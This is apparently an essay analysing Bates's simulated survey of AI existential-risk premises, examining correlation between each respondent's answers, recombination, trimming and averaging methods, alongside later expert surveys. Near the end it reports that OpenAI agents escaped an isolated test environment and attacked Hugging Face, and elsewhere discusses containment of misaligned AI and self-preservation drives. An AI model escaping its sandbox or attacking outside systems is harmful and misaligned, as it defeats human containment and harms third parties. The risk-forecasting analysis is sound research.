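The value of asking the builder also depends on how reliable he is. If he identifies the electrician correctly only four times out of five, the owner should still rewire when the builder names Smith and do nothing when he doesn't. But the value of asking falls from about $6,200 to about $2,500, because the builder's mistakes sometimes lead to needless work and sometimes leave a dangerous house unrepaired.

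Bates's advice is sound if there is something comparable to find out about AI, but his simulation can't show whether there is. It identifies questions on which people's answers vary widely and strongly affect the overall risk. People may disagree about such a question because no feasible research can settle it. Containment might still be a good research topic, but an argument for it would have to show what experiments researchers could run and what funders would do differently after seeing the results.

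The benefit of reducing a risk can also depend on whether the risk is moderate or is either very low or very high. Suppose a safety program would halve the odds of a catastrophe. If the risk is 50 percent, the program lowers it to 33 percent, a reduction of 17 percentage points. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 1 or 99 percent, the overall risk is still 50 percent, but the program lowers the 1 percent to about 0.5 and the 99 percent to about 98. The average reduction is only 0.7 points, because the outcome is nearly certain either way.

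This reasoning assumes that the program can't affect which of the two risks we face. Rheingans-Yoo made this point with his urns, using them to show that an overall risk of 10 percent can have many different distributions. Safety work can do the most good when the choice of urn almost settles the outcome, provided the work can influence that choice. If it can affect only the final draw, this may be where it is least useful, because there is little left to change. He therefore recommends splitting the risk by factors the program can't control, estimating the program's effect in each case, and averaging the results.

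He applied this to the second question in Bates's survey, on whether aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. Suppose a quarter of experts answer close to 0 percent and three-quarters answer close to 100 percent. One interpretation is that the difficulty is a fixed fact of nature, set by chance. Work on the problem might then achieve little, because it is either unnecessary or hopeless.

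The same answers fit a different situation, in which the difficulty depends on who can build AGI. If anyone can, many developers will have no alignment team and will find the task almost impossible. If only well-funded organizations can, they will add an alignment team and find it easy. In this situation, a policy that raised the chance of restricted access from 25 to 50 percent would lower the probability of the premise from 75 to 50 percent, whereas it would leave that probability at 75 percent if the difficulty were a fact of nature.

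## Evidence that each forecaster's answers hang together

Bates drew each synthetic forecaster's six answers separately, so an optimist's answer to one question was often combined with a pessimist's answer to another. This changes the result if people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who expects alignment to be easy may also expect humans to keep control of a misaligned system. In the discussion under his essay, Bates called this problem the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk.

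### Aida and Bjorn

The commenter who raised the objection imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, whom we trust equally. Aida gives each of six premises a probability of 10 percent, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Aida's overall risk estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and Bjorn's is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent.

The commenter contrasted the arithmetic mean of these two totals, 47 percent, with their geometric mean of odds, 0.4 percent, and attributed the lower figure to splitting the forecasts into steps, but calculating it doesn't involve any splitting. Which average to use and whether to recombine the answers are separate choices, so there are four possible results.

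| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole forecasters | 47% | 0.4% |
| Recombined answers | 2.6% | 0.1% |

We recombine the answers by tossing a coin for each premise to choose between Aida's answer and Bjorn's. This gives 64 equally likely combinations, and we multiply the six answers in each. The average answer to each premise is 54.5 percent, so the arithmetic mean of the products is 0.545⁶, or 2.6 percent. Averaging the log odds of the products and converting back to a probability gives 0.1 percent.

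The 47 percent is correct if one of the two forecasters is right about everything and we can't tell which. The 2.6 percent is correct if a separate coin flip decides who is right about each premise, so that Aida is no more or less likely to be right about containment if she is right about alignment. There is then only a 1 in 32 chance that the same person is right throughout. The 0.4 percent makes sense if we treat the two totals as estimates of the same situation by equally well informed people. It is so low because one in a million is much further from even odds than 94 percent is. The 0.1 percent requires pooling the overall views of 64 forecasters, 62 of whom are hypothetical.

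Recombining also produces many more low-risk worlds. If one person is right about everything, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is below 3 percent. After recombining, 57 of the 64 combinations, or 89 percent, have a risk below 3 percent.

Asking each forecaster for conditional probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Someone who trusts Aida and Bjorn equally gives the first premise 54.5 percent. If it turns out to be true, Bjorn deserves about 91 percent of our trust, because he had considered it almost ten times as likely as Aida had. The probability of the second premise is then 90.8 percent. By the same reasoning, the third premise gets 98.1 percent and the last three about 99 percent each. The six probabilities multiply to 47 percent. Using 54.5 percent every time ignores what we would learn about whom to trust if the earlier premises were true. The commenter made the same point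 in reverse, saying that if we learn Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should trust him less on the other five.

Bates replied that he thought 0.4 percent was the better summary, because the arithmetic mean is almost the same whether Aida forecasts one in a million or 1 percent. Changing her forecast to 1 percent would indeed raise the mean only from 47.1 to 47.6 percent. But a small rise is correct if we want to know how likely a catastrophe is. We give Aida only a 50 percent chance of being right, and the change adds only one percentage point of risk if she is.

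### The same comparison for the survey

Another commenter suggested comparing the synthetic forecasts with the products of each real respondent's own answers. Bates calculated the average of each set.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole respondents | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Recombined answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Recombining doesn't change the answers to any question, only which answers go together. By the theorem on means, the two arithmetic means should therefore be about equal if people's answers to different questions are unrelated. For two premises X and Y, the general rule is

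E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive when people who answer above the average on one question tend to do so on the other. With six questions there are further terms for groups of three or more, but the interpretation is similar. A mean of products well above the product of means shows that high answers tend to come from the same people.

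The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated risks have a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points, judging from the shares that Bates and his commenters reported. If we assigned the survey answers at random to 42 people and multiplied each person's answers together, the mean of the products would usually be within two or three points of 9.7 percent. The actual mean is more than seven points higher.

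Missing answers may explain part of it. The simulation draws only from answers that people gave, but if someone skipped a question, their answers can't be properly multiplied together. Bates didn't explain how he handled such cases. The product function in a spreadsheet usually skips blank cells, which has the same effect as treating them as 100 percent. If he used it, both figures for whole respondents are somewhat too high.

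The fall from 17.3 to 1.6 percent is almost elevenfold. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the result by 6 to 7.5, depending on whether we switch before or after recombining. Recombining divides it by 1.4 to 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of average therefore accounts for about 75 to 85 percent of the fall.

Recombining answers from different forecasters matters more to anyone who accepts the arithmetic mean as the probability to bet at. It lowers the mean from 17.3 percent, above the Future Fund's 15 percent, to 9.65 percent, well below it. The survey gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate if each person's answers are kept together.

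Bates took the comparison to mean that recombining might be lowering his result by about 50 percent, which he didn't think was a serious problem when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That response is reasonable for the difference between 2.3 and 1.6 percent, but less convincing for the arithmetic mean, because a change from 15 to 7 percent counted as major in the contest.

### Low answers from the same people

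Bates also counted how many answers below 10 percent each respondent gave. Five people gave one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. The table compares these counts with those we would expect if the same 19 low answers were scattered at random among 42 people who each answered six questions.

| Answers below 10% | Respondents | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26.1 |
| One | 5 | 13.1 |
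| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

Bates acknowledged some sign of consistent optimism here, but not enough to change his conclusion. He guessed that chance alone would produce about one person with two low answers. The calculated number is two or three, so that row of the table is unremarkable. The last row is much harder to explain by chance, which would produce three or more people with at least three low answers each only about 0.07 percent of the time.

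Recombining the answers gives more forecasters at least one answer below 10 percent. Only 24 percent of the respondents gave one, but about 38 percent of synthetic forecasters would have one even if the 19 low answers were spread evenly over the questions. If all 19 were answers to the same question, 45 percent would.

A few consistent optimists therefore have a disproportionate influence. A respondent with three low answers is one of 42, or 2.4 percent of the sample. After recombining, about 7 percent of synthetic forecasters have at least one of that person's low answers, and one low answer is enough to keep the overall risk below 10 percent. The commenter who pointed this out asked what would happen if Bates left out the most extreme answers.

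### Bates's correlation table

In his reply to the Aida and Bjorn example, Bates posted a table of correlations between the answers to each pair of questions. He highlighted those that would arise less than one time in 20 if the answers were unrelated. More correlations met this threshold than chance would produce, and most of them involved the question about how hard alignment is. Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones, which he accepted as some evidence of a general tendency toward optimism or pessimism. He still thought it reasonable to treat the answers as independent.

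The commenter found the correlations smaller than expected and called the table reassuring. But with only 42 respondents, a correlation has to be about 0.30 before it passes Bates's test, and there are 15 pairs of questions, so weaker correlations can add up. Suppose the answers to each of the six questions have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of questions has a correlation of r. The mean of the products is then approximately

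μ⁶ × (1 + 15rσ²/μ²).

With a mean of 68 percent, a standard deviation of 30 points and no correlation, this gives 9.9 percent. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 15.7 percent. Yet in a survey of this size, about three-quarters of the 15 correlations would fail the test.

Bates also said in his defense that he had tried a shorter chain, merging steps that might be impossible to tell apart, and had again found many low-risk worlds. Merging steps deals with a close link between two neighboring steps, but not with an outlook that affects all six. If we merge two pairs of premises in the Aida and Bjorn example and recombine the four remaining steps, the arithmetic mean rises from 2.6 to 7.3 percent, which is still far below 47 percent.

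A different commenter objected that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, because the model multiplies them. Suppose four people answer two questions with 90 and 30 percent, 30 and 90 percent, 10 and 10 percent, and 1 and 1 percent. The ordinary correlation is only 0.25, but the correlation between the logarithms is 0.89. The ordinary correlation gives little weight to the difference between 1 and 10 percent, although raising one answer from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the product by ten.

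Which correlation is more useful depends on the question. The ordinary covariance is exactly what matters for the arithmetic mean of two premises, while the correlation between their logarithms is more informative about how often the overall risk is extremely low. Bates thinks the distribution matters more than any average, so the objection is a good one.

Even a table based on logarithms would compare only two questions at a time. The first commenter also asked how much of the variation in the log odds a single underlying factor could explain. Answering this would show more directly whether the respondents differ mainly in general optimism.

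### When recombining removes error and when it destroys information

One person's answers might be correlated for two reasons. First, the premises may depend on the same facts. For example, if AI proves more revolutionary than people expect, developers will have stronger incentives to deploy it and connect it to powerful tools, and everyone else will find it harder to stop. Second, the correlation may come from the person. A gloomy person, for instance, may give high answers to all six questions even if the premises are unrelated.

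The right treatment depends on which of these is responsible. Suppose half of the respondents answer 50 percent to all six questions and the other half answer 90 percent. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives overall risks of 1.6 and 53.1 percent, which average 27.4 percent. If we instead draw the answer to each question independently from all respondents, the mean risk is 0.7⁶, or 11.8 percent.

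Now suppose that the correct probability for every premise is 70 percent, but temperament makes half of the respondents answer 20 points too low and the other half 20 points too high. Recombining gives the correct overall risk, 11.8 percent. Keeping each person's answers together would apply that person's bias to all six premises, and the two errors would no longer cancel.

But the same answers could come from people who disagree about a single fact, such as how careful AI developers are. If that fact makes the probability of every premise either 50 percent or 90 percent, and the two cases are equally likely, the correct risk is 27.4 percent. Recombining the answers would then lose the information that the probabilities are high or low together.

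The survey answers are identical in the two cases, so we can't determine which applies from the answers alone. We also need to know why people answered as they did. The commenter who proposed comparing whole and synthetic forecasters recognized this, and added that recombining answers might make better use of a small sample. It does if the answers are unrelated, because the mean of 42 whole products depends heavily on a few people with high totals.

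Sandberg and colleagues had reason to suspect error in the published Drake estimates because past authors seemed to have chosen their numbers to reach a particular total. Bates didn't identify a comparable mistake that would explain why respondents who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others.

### Two valves with the same unknown failure rate

Engineers who estimate nuclear accident risk often deal with links that come from the facts. Lecture slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, distinguish random uncertainty from uncertainty about the state of the world. For example, the number of times a safety relief valve works before it fails is random, but the valve's true failure rate is fixed, and engineers can reduce their uncertainty about it.

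Suppose an accident happens only if two valves of the same design both fail. Each has a probability p of failing when needed, and one failure doesn't cause the other. If we knew p, the chance that both fail would be p². If we are uncertain about p, with a mean of m and a variance of s², the chance is

E[p²] = m² + s²,

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. An analyst who draws a separate failure rate for each valve gets only m². The valves have the same unknown rate, so the variance of that rate has to be added to the product of the means.

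For example, suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. The mean is 1 percent, so drawing p separately for each valve gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. The correct figure is 1.81 in 10,000. The error grows with the uncertainty and with the number of valves. If the logarithm of p follows a bell curve and there is a 5 percent chance that p is more than ten times its median, separate draws understate the chance that two valves fail by a factor of about 7, and the chance that three fail by a factor of about 360.

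Engineers call this link the state-of-knowledge correlation. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, covers it in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), its guidance for reactor safety analysts. One aim of the guidance is to identify when a calculation based on point estimates isn't good enough.

Deng (2018) reports that analysts often get about the same result from putting the mean of each input into a risk model as from averaging many random draws, as long as the draws leave out the state-of-knowledge correlation. Bates's results fit this pattern, since the mean of his simulated risks almost equaled the product of the mean answers. This confirms that he drew the answers independently, but it is not evidence that drawing them independently was correct.

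The same formula applies to Aida and Bjorn. Their answers to each premise have a mean of 0.545 and a standard deviation of 0.445. For a chain of two premises, the product of the means is 0.297. If the same person is right about both premises, we add the variance, 0.198, and get 0.495.

Two premises about AI are less alike than two valves of the same design. Whether developers have strong incentives to deploy a system and whether humans can contain it are different questions, though some of the same facts may bear on both. The amount to add for two premises is therefore the correlation between their uncertain probabilities multiplied by the two standard deviations. This equals the full variance only if the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 1.

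### Camps among AI forecasters

If AI forecasters fall into camps that give mostly high or mostly low answers to the premises, a synthetic forecaster will often combine views that hardly anyone would hold together. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration provides some evidence of such camps. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts.

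At the start, the median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25 percent in the concerned group and 0.10 percent among the skeptics. After the median concerned participant had spent 31 hours on the project and the median skeptic 80, the median forecast was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

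The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These steps overlap with Bates's questions about alignment and disempowerment. But the groups agreed about another step, whether AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 88 percent in the concerned group and 90 percent among the skeptics.

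Some of the disagreement came from more general beliefs. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Either belief could affect a person's answers to several premises at once.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is partly due to the design. We can't learn from the project how many forecasters hold views in between. The researchers compared overall forecasts and reasons for disagreement, which is not enough to calculate how strongly answers to a chain like Bates's would correlate.

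The two final medians also illustrate a weakness of summary figures, which is that one disagreement between two camps can produce almost the same figures as independent disagreements about six premises. If we treat 20 and 0.12 percent as equally credible, their arithmetic mean is 10.1 percent, their geometric mean of odds is 1.7 percent, and there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is below 3 percent. Bates's results were 9.65 percent, 1.6 percent and about half, although the match is a coincidence.

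The difference would matter to anyone deciding what to investigate. If either Aida or Bjorn is right about everything, learning that the first premise is true raises the overall risk from 47 to 86 percent, because we would then trust Bjorn on all the other premises. If the premises are separate disagreements, learning the same thing raises the risk only from 2.6 to 4.8 percent. Real camps may be harder to test. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions answerable by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them.

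In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a larger group of people, who were not selected for their disagreement. The 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool." Those who believed advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent."

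The statements about goals and off switches resemble parts of Bates's chain, so the correlations between them support the view that a person's answers hang together. Their correlation with the statement about overstated risk is less informative, because that statement is an overall judgment of the danger and should depend on the others. The correlations also don't establish that there are two separate groups, since a continuous range of people, from relaxed to very worried, could produce the same pattern.

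The sample is also limited because only about 10 percent of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program. The survey measured agreement on a five-point scale rather than probabilities, so we can't use it to calculate how much recombining answers would change a risk estimate.

Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. If unfamiliarity made several of a person's answers too low, part of the link between those answers would reflect error.

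The evidence for this explanation is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. When Field gave participants one of four short texts at random, the texts' effects on their views did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although a short text is a limited test.

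*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later used the same division between a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent. It presents several scenarios, each with four component probabilities that fit a particular expert's overall estimate. Each scenario therefore represents a single outlook, but its component probabilities are rough guesses chosen to match the overall estimate, so they don't provide new evidence about which beliefs go together.

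### Partly recombining the answers

The evidence of shared outlooks is a reason not to recombine answers as freely as Bates did, but it doesn't justify assuming that one forecaster is right about everything. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn suggested a copula, a function that joins several distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. A simpler procedure shows how much the degree of dependence matters. We pick Aida or Bjorn at random as the main forecaster. For each premise, we then use the main forecaster's answer with a fixed probability, and the other forecaster's otherwise.

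| Chance of using the main forecaster's answer | Arithmetic mean of the risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6% |

Even a 10 percent chance of switching between forecasters at each premise lowers the risk from 47 to 27 percent. The risk falls this much because Aida and Bjorn give extreme answers, and a single answer from Aida divides the product by almost ten.

Bates's respondents differ less consistently from question to question, so the range for his survey is much narrower. Partly recombining their answers would probably give an arithmetic mean between 9.65 and 17.3 percent. The Future Fund's estimate of 15 percent lies within that range, so whether the survey supports a lower estimate depends on how much of the link between each person's answers reflects the facts.

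## Evidence on how reliable the respondents are

Each of Bates's 42 respondents counts equally, whether we mix answers from different people or keep each person's answers together. Someone who guessed is as likely to supply an answer to a synthetic forecaster as someone who has studied AI for years. This equal weighting matters more because careless answers mostly lower the result in a chain of premises instead of canceling out.

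### How careless answers lower the risk

Suppose everyone who thinks about the six questions answers 70 percent to each, which gives an overall risk of 11.8 percent. Now suppose that one answer in 20 is a slip that comes out as 1 percent. About 26 percent of synthetic forecasters draw at least one slip and so have a risk below 1 percent, even though nobody thinks any premise is unlikely. The geometric mean of odds falls to 3.5 percent and the arithmetic mean to 8.7 percent. Slips to 99 percent at the same rate would raise the arithmetic mean only to 13.3 percent.

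Recombining answers also increases a single respondent's influence, since someone who gives three low answers affects 1 − (41/42)³, or about 7 percent, of synthetic forecasters. If the three answers are all 1 percent, all of those forecasters fall below Bates's 3 percent threshold. About 51 percent of his runs fell below it. If his sample contained one such person, and that person had given ordinary answers instead, the share would have been about 47 percent, so one careless respondent could determine whether low-risk worlds are in the majority.

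Changing three of one person's answers from 70 to 1 percent lowers the geometric mean of odds by about a quarter, whether or not we recombine the answers, but it lowers the arithmetic mean of the recombined risks by only about 7 percent.

### The simulation without the extreme answers

A commenter asked Bates to test how much the most extreme answers mattered, following the example of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. When Samotsvety estimated nuclear risk, it dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each step and averaged the other five. The commenter thought Bates had more reason to do this than Samotsvety did, because his respondents might have thought little about AI risk, disliked the way he divided up the question, or had no practice in giving probabilities.

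Bates reran the simulation without the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question, or about four answers at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. Dropping high answers can only lower the result, so the whole increase came from dropping low ones.

Very low risks became much less common, and more runs gave results near the new average. Bates noted that the distribution still leaned toward low risks, but he didn't report the new share below 3 percent. The geometric mean of odds was 7 percent, so that share is probably well under half. If so, his claim that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world depends on the most extreme fifth of the answers.

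After the trimming, only one question, whether humans could contain a misaligned AI, still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. Bates accepted that his explanation for the low results therefore no longer really applied. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked, and said he didn't know enough about AI to judge whether dropping the extremes was reasonable.

He defended wide ranges in general with a comparison to cancer drug trials, but the range in that example is much narrower than the ones his argument needs. If the trial's best estimate is 1.5 times the rivals' effect and its low end is 1 times, a high end the same ratio above the best estimate would be 2.25 times, so the whole range would span a factor of 2.25. The comparison supports some uncertainty about each premise, but not a factor of ten.

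### Whether trimming removes error or real doubt

In the example with slips, trimming removes the mistakes and restores the correct risk of 11.8 percent. But suppose the answers of 1 percent come from people who noticed something the others missed, and each premise has a 1 in 20 chance of being that unlikely. Then the correct risk is 8.7 percent, and trimming overstates it by more than a third.

There is some evidence that Bates's low answers include errors. There was a tenfold gap between respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk and the products of their answers to the six separate questions, so some people must have given answers that didn't fit their own overall view.

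However, a low answer isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. After 80 hours of work, the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration still put the risk at 0.12 percent. Someone with that estimate who gave three of Bates's premises 90 percent each would have to give the other three about 12 percent each. Someone slightly more skeptical would give answers below 10 percent, which trimming might remove.

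A better check for careless answers would ignore whether they are high or low. Bates's survey asked for the overall risk as well as the probability of each of the six steps, so he could have compared the product of each person's steps with their direct estimate. Someone whose steps multiply to 0.001 percent but who puts the overall risk at 5 percent has probably misread a question or failed to think through the chain. Asking that person to look again would be more informative than deleting the lowest answer.

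### Who answers surveys about AI risk

Another commenter suspected that the choice of respondents mattered more than anything Bates did with their numbers, and pointed to a May 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Bensinger contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. All 44 gave a probability above 1.6 percent, the lowest being 1.9 percent.

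This is weaker evidence against Bates than it seems, because nearly all of his respondents also gave direct estimates above 1.6 percent. The two samples mostly agree, and the low figure came from dividing the question into steps and from the choice of average.

Bensinger's survey also shows how much answers depend on the question. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered 50 percent to the second question but added that their answer would be about 15 percent on a narrower reading. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) had asked safety and governance researchers the previous August about an existential catastrophe from AI with any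 cause. That question was broader, so its answers should have been higher, but they were lower than those in Bensinger's survey.

These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The research group AI Impacts published a much larger one in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analyzed 1,580 responses. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question.

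| Survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021, too little safety research | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021, AI not doing what deployers intended | The same 44 people | 30% | 40% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | 10% | 18.3% |
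| Harvard event | Audience members | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap between its answers and those of the AI researchers.

The AI Impacts sample is much broader, but only about 10 percent of the people invited responded. Of those who answered the questions on extinction or disempowerment, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to about 95 percent, if they would all have given at least 10 percent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but we can't establish that from the responses alone.

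AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related worry that unconcerned people might give up partway through. In the 2023 survey, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and even on the most pessimistic assumptions the median would still have been 5 percent. These figures don't account for people who never started. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

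AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic venues. Interviews with lab employees can't fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from a Czech technology site, describes 12 interviews with current and former employees that the nonprofit Palisade Research published. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented.

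The answers are also getting old. In December 2024, 34 percent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower AI development over the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The difference may come from the samples or the wording, but some researchers may also have changed their minds.

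Adding respondents helps only if they bring new information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. According to the paper, the models' answers aren't independent and probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Their agreement with the latest AI Impacts median is therefore not a second piece of evidence. Answers from people who have read the same polls and essays may also lack independence, though to a lesser degree.

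### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. The analyst asks the experts the study's main questions, along with calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5 percent chance of being below the low value, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 calibration questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in the four intervals.

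If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fall in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share and n is the number of questions, Cooke measures the mismatch by

2n × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table gives approximate scores for three invented experts.

| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
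|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The last expert was far too confident, since half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The second score varies much less than the first, so an overconfident expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

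Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. When they used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies. This test is too easy because it rewards experts who were merely lucky on those questions. When they set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, but the equally weighted combinations were better calibrated on the remaining questions. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had found a smaller and less certain advantage in an earlier test.

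These results support using performance weights when the calibration questions resemble the ones that matter. Bates couldn't have applied Cooke's method to his survey, because he asked no questions with known answers and recorded no ranges. A new survey could include both, but its calibration questions would need to test the knowledge relevant to each premise.

### Accuracy records of AI forecasters

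The best available record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting both short-term developments and the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, so the estimate differs about eightfold depending on which group is used.

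In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

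It is tempting to conclude that the experts deserve more trust about extinction as well. But when the institute compared individuals, it found no clear relationship between their accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The effect of this on a weighted average is easy to calculate. If person i has a weight of wᵢ and a risk estimate of pᵢ, then

Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = p̄ + Cov(w, p)/w̄,

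where p̄ and w̄ are the ordinary averages. When accuracy is unrelated to the risk estimates, the covariance is close to zero, and weighting by accuracy leaves the arithmetic mean almost unchanged.

The short-term questions covered many subjects, so a score based only on AI questions might have favored the forecasters who gave higher estimates of risk. But even such a score would mostly test whether someone can predict what AI will be able to do. That skill is relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, which Bates left out because he assumed AGI would exist. A forecaster who is wrong by ten years about AI's progress in mathematics competitions can still be right about whether humans could contain a misaligned system.

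The institute continues this work with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was again substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If the experts keep underestimating progress, we should move their capability forecasts upward, but we can't tell from this alone how far to move their estimates of catastrophe.

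The panel might eventually provide better evidence. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the panel collects specific forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026, the researchers also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. Because the same people made both kinds of forecast, the researchers can check whether accurate forecasters view the risk differently.

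Forecasting questions about safety failures would test Bates's premises more closely than questions about benchmarks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Forecasts of how often such escapes will happen and how quickly people will stop them would at least concern containment, though they would still involve much weaker systems than the ones in Bates's chain.

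### Whether such probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject AI risk forecasts as a basis for government decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

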